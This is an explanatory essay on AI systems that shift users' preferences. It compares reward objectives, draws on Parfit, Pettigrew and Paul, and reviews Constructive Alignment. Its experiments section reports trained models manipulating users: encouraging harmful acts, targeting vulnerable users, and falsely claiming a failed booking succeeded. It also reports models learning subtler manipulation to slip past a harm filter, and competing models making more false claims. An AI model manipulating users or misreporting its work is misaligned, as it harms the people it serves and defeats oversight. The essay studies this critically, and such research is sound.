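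Adding up each moment's reward assumes that the scores of different selves are on the same scale, even if, as a defender could say, Bob's later enjoyment is real and should count. Carroll and colleagues give a second example in which this assumption leads to an odd result. In the original state, a person gives inaction a score of 5 and influence a score of 0. In the state that influence produces, they give inaction 25 and influence 20. Inaction earns 15 over three steps from the original state, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Both selves prefer inaction, but the sum is higher for influence because the changed person gives both actions higher scores.

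Protecting people's original preferences does not always seem right. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once she has energy she wants more of them. The same numbers can describe her case and Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but an objective that uses only those numbers has to treat the two cases the same way.

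### Serving the preference a person starts with

An agent that judges everything by a person's initial reward function gains nothing by making them easier to please. This seems to solve Bob's problem, but the agent can still harm people. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate it.

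The best policy by the ambitious Derek's judgment is to push him into poetry and keep him there. The later Derek then scores his life at −10 per step, or −1,000 over 100 steps, but the initial reward function doesn't include those scores. The agent has also changed Derek's preferences, although its objective didn't reward the change itself.

Initial preferences can cause *reward lock-in* as well. Suppose a developer trains a reward model after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist. The optimal policy under that model keeps showing him conspiracies. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance, the policy tries to turn him into a conspiracy theorist again, whatever he now wants.

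Retraining the reward model periodically doesn't necessarily help. Natural Bob prefers inaction by 110 points, but after the system has influenced him, he prefers conspiracies by 200. A reward model retrained on a new survey would accurately reflect this preference, and so would reward the system for continuing. Giving recent choices more weight, which is a sensible response to ordinary drift, would make matters worse by discounting the evidence of what Bob wanted before the system changed him.

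Retraining can help a system discover ways to influence users that nobody designed it to look for. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one video at a time, without planning ahead, by choosing whichever has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Its developers then retrain the predictions on sessions from the latest version, and those sessions include the effects of its later recommendations. Alternating between choosing the best predicted action and re-estimating the predictions is a standard way to solve a long-horizon problem. With accurate enough estimates, the recommender converges on the policy that a long-term planner would choose. Real recommenders have noisy estimates and changing audiences, so nobody knows how close they come to that policy.

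### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to which of a person's changing preferences should count. The first three in the table use the same sum, Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and differ only in whether θ is the person's state at each step, at the end or at the start.

| Objective | What the agent optimises | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, judged by the person at that step | The person living through a moment judges it | It can pay to make people easier to please |
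| Final reward | Every step, judged by the person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections don't count, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
| Initial reward | Every step, judged by the person at the start | Changing the judge brings no direct benefit | Lock-in, or misery for a later self |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, judged by the person as they would have been without the agent | People can develop, but the agent gains nothing from altering the judge | It can't credit improvements on natural development, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
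| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's development unchanged | It rules out influence completely | It also rules out good influence, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, judged by the person now | The agent can't plan to exploit later changes | It is less capable and can still choose clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Every step, judged by one chosen reward function | It works if the choice is right | Someone has to choose, and pursuing it can turn the person against it |
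| ParetoUD | A policy at least as good as inaction for every self, and not dominated by another such policy | No self is worse off than without the agent | Often only inaction qualifies |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD guarantee that the agent leaves both natural Bob and Derek alone, and they do so by having it take no action. Real-time reward protects Derek but not Bob. Initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward protect Bob if he starts in his natural state, but they don't protect Derek. Privileged reward protects both only if someone picks the right version of each person to serve.

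Common training methods don't match any one row exactly. RLHF for language models resembles final reward if we treat every word as a step, since annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. If we treat each whole response as one step, RLHF resembles myopic reward. Both comparisons are approximate because the annotators are often not the people the model will later serve.

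*Coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is a kind of privileged reward. An agent would serve the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought faster, among other improvements. No one is in that position, so the agent would have to guess those preferences.

### Short and long planning horizons

A shorter planning horizon prevents influence that takes a long time to achieve or to benefit the system, as in Bob's case, where the system needs three steps to benefit from changing him. But it doesn't prevent clickbait, which gets a click today and makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system planning one step ahead doesn't account for that loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

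Longer horizons create the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system that maximises real-time reward will always influence the person if it plans far enough ahead. The conditions are:

- The problem is finite, and each action has a certain outcome.
- The person has two possible reward functions, and starts with the first.
- The only way to reach the second is for the agent to take a particular action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent.
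- After the change, some policy earns a higher long-run average reward than any policy that never causes the change, by more than some positive amount ε.

The proof relies on changing someone losing a fixed number of points, while the gain from the change keeps growing. If the change loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point a day, the total gain exceeds the loss after 1,000 days. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can return to his natural state, but the same arithmetic applies. The theorem also doesn't imply that the influence is harmful, since teaching someone to enjoy reading could meet all the conditions.

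Influence can also be the better choice only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative. Its total reward is higher only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A recommender can influence users in many ways, with different patterns of reward over time, so lengthening the horizon to remove the incentive for clickbait could create an incentive to encourage addiction.

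### Past selves, future selves and choices that change the chooser

Philosophers discussed conflicts between a person's successive selves long before AI assistants existed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit contrasts the self-interest theory, on which it is rational for people to do what is best for their lives as a whole, with the present-aim theory, on which it is rational to do what best achieves their current aims.

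Parfit's poet is a problem for the idea that all times count equally. The young man's desire to be a poet was not conditional on his still having it later, so losing the desire doesn't in itself cancel it. Yet few people think that an older man who no longer cares about poetry has a reason to write poems for his younger self's sake. If a past desire stops counting because the person no longer has it, why should a future desire count before they have it? One answer is that the future person will have to live with the consequences. This answer works well for choices about flights and meals, but less well for ambitions such as Derek's, which were never about feeling good.

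Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should decide by taking a weighted average of the utilities of all their different selves. Applied to the three-step totals for Bob, a simple version of this rule favours showing conspiracies if the conspiracy theorist's judgement gets more than about 35% of the weight. This assumes that the two selves' scores are comparable. Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward, but add that people may revise the weights as they change. Natural Bob might give his possible future self 10% of the weight, and that future self might then give himself 90%, so a plan that seemed right at the start would no longer seem right halfway through.

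In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul doubts that people can choose rationally, in the usual sense, when they can't know what an experience will be like and it may change what they care about. A central example is whether to have a first child. A person's present preferences are uninformed and their future preferences depend on the choice, so neither is a neutral basis for deciding. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. An assistant can't answer that question by predicting satisfaction more accurately, which is a reason for it to leave such decisions to the person.

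### Present authority, promises and unanimity

The simplest answer is that the agent should plan according to what the person wants now, and make new plans when they change their mind. This respects people's autonomy and avoids the worst of what happens to Derek, since the agent would stop encouraging him once he disliked being a poet. But it would still have pushed him into poetry, and it would keep showing Bob conspiracy theories after he had become a conspiracy theorist. The case for following current preferences is strongest when the agent had little to do with changing them.

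It also gives Alice no way to bind herself. Economists have long studied why people want to do this. Robert Strotz discussed commitment devices in 1955, and Thomas Schelling later studied how people try to control their own behaviour, such as smoking. In a harder case from Parfit, a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to give it, even if he later begs her to. If he changes his mind at 50, she has to decide whether she made the promise to him or to his younger self.

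If the person can't switch it off, an AI assistant could keep such promises more reliably than most spouses. That reliability also makes the commitment dangerous, because Alice's health may have recovered or her doctor may have changed her diet since she gave the instruction. When she first gives it, the assistant could ask what should release it, such as a doctor's advice or a day's delay. It would then have Alice's own rule for resolving the conflict. But the rule would cover only changes she foresees, and someone might already have influenced her when she set it.

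Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is to act only where all selves agree. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among these policies, the agent picks one that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off. Suppose Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook that Taylor might become prefers cooking, and the teacher prefers teaching, but both think that staying stuck would be worse. The agent may therefore encourage either career, although the rule doesn't say which.

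Inaction always passes the test of unambiguous desirability, which is why *Constructive Alignment* criticises this rule, but ParetoUD as a whole excludes inaction when every self prefers something else, as in Taylor's case. A more serious problem is that every reachable self has a veto. A course on judging evidence might help Bob avoid conspiracy theories, but a conspiracy-theorist Bob who might never exist could block it. To remove that veto, someone would have to judge that Bob's preferences illegitimate, which the rule was meant to avoid.

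### What models learn from users' approval

Training experiments show that these incentives can affect real models, at least with simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After each round of training, they collected new conversations and ratings and trained the model again. They used 128,000 starting prompts in four settings:

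- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the model highly if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- When asked to book travel, the model got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to do it.
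- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with extreme views.

The smoking case is the closest to Bob's. The researchers programmed the users to enjoy the harmful action if they took it, which raised their later ratings and so rewarded the model for pushing them towards it. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. All the conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short horizon did not prevent the problem.

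Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. This kind of harm is easy to miss. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the trained models no worse than the original.

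Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The 2% result may overstate how easily a model can find vulnerable people. The researchers had a language model write a background for each user, implying that the user was either independent or gullible and dependent. Models don't get such descriptions of real users, although a long history of conversations might reveal as much. Gârbacea warns that a personalised system could use this knowledge to shift people's preferences for commercial or political gain, and calls this "preference laundering" because the system would appear to be serving the user's wishes.

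*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who chose between pairs of messages and explained their choices. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and the explanations, then used GPT-4o to check new messages for false claims.

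| Task | Model | Win rate above 50% against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

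False claims became more common in five of the six cases and less common in the sixth. The link between winning and lying is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7% of its original level. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's version 520 times out of 925, or 56%. Misrepresentation had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, so most of that advantage must have come from something else.

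Neither study measured whether anyone's preferences changed for long, but both show that training on approval can teach a model to exploit its judges. That alone makes approval an unreliable guide to what people want. Evidence about lasting changes has to come from real people. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment in which a group of Facebook users deactivated their accounts before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The experiment comes close to comparing people with and without a system's influence, although it covers a whole platform rather than one algorithm.

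### Steering how preferences develop

If systems inevitably influence people, designers could try to control that influence instead of eliminating it. This is the aim of *Constructive Alignment*, which Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026. They propose that a system should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
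- *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person, looking back at the end, doesn't reject what happened.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far the system moves their preferences from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

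Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob will endorse his conversion once he is a conspiracy theorist. The other constraints have to stop the system from converting him, and epistemic integrity could do so if the theories are false. This is an advantage over the eight objectives, which don't check whether someone's preferences rest on false beliefs. Epistemic integrity wouldn't help Derek, though, because he need not have any false beliefs.

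The mathematics of bounded influence needs more work. At each time t, it measures

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀. Both the total over time and each Δ(t) must stay below a limit. The limit on each Δ(t) is supposed to control how fast preferences change, but it caps only their distance from the baseline, so the system could move someone the whole permitted distance in one step. Averages can also hide influence. If a recommender is equally likely to push a moderate voter to the far left or the far right, their expected position may not move, and the measured influence would be zero.

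The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline is inaction, a strict limit protects Bob but also stops the trainer from helping Diana, since the two cases have the same numbers. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system could use a human tutor as its baseline. By analogy, using a human trainer as the baseline would allow nudges for Diana, but whoever chooses that baseline has already decided that she ought to exercise.

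This leaves the proposal open to criticism as paternalistic. It defines well-being to include objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, so a system could override what someone wants because it estimates that something else would be better for them. Kanwal and Tran say that intervention may be necessary when existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They acknowledge that the constraints involve value judgements, and argue that it is better to state these openly than to leave them hidden in a system's design.

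That is a good argument for disclosing and measuring influence, but it doesn't justify influencing people in any particular direction. Limits on deception and on the speed of change restrict what a company can do to its users, while an official definition of flourishing gives the company a reason to do more. The proposal is also a theoretical sketch with no experiments, so nobody knows whether a system could estimate well-being or hidden preferences accurately enough to apply it.

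Users could set some of the terms themselves. Diana could ask for a trainer that pushes her, choose how hard it may push, and decide when that permission ends. This influence is much easier to defend than influence a company chose for her. But the next time she is tired, she may tell the trainer to stop, and it will face the same choice as Alice's assistant.
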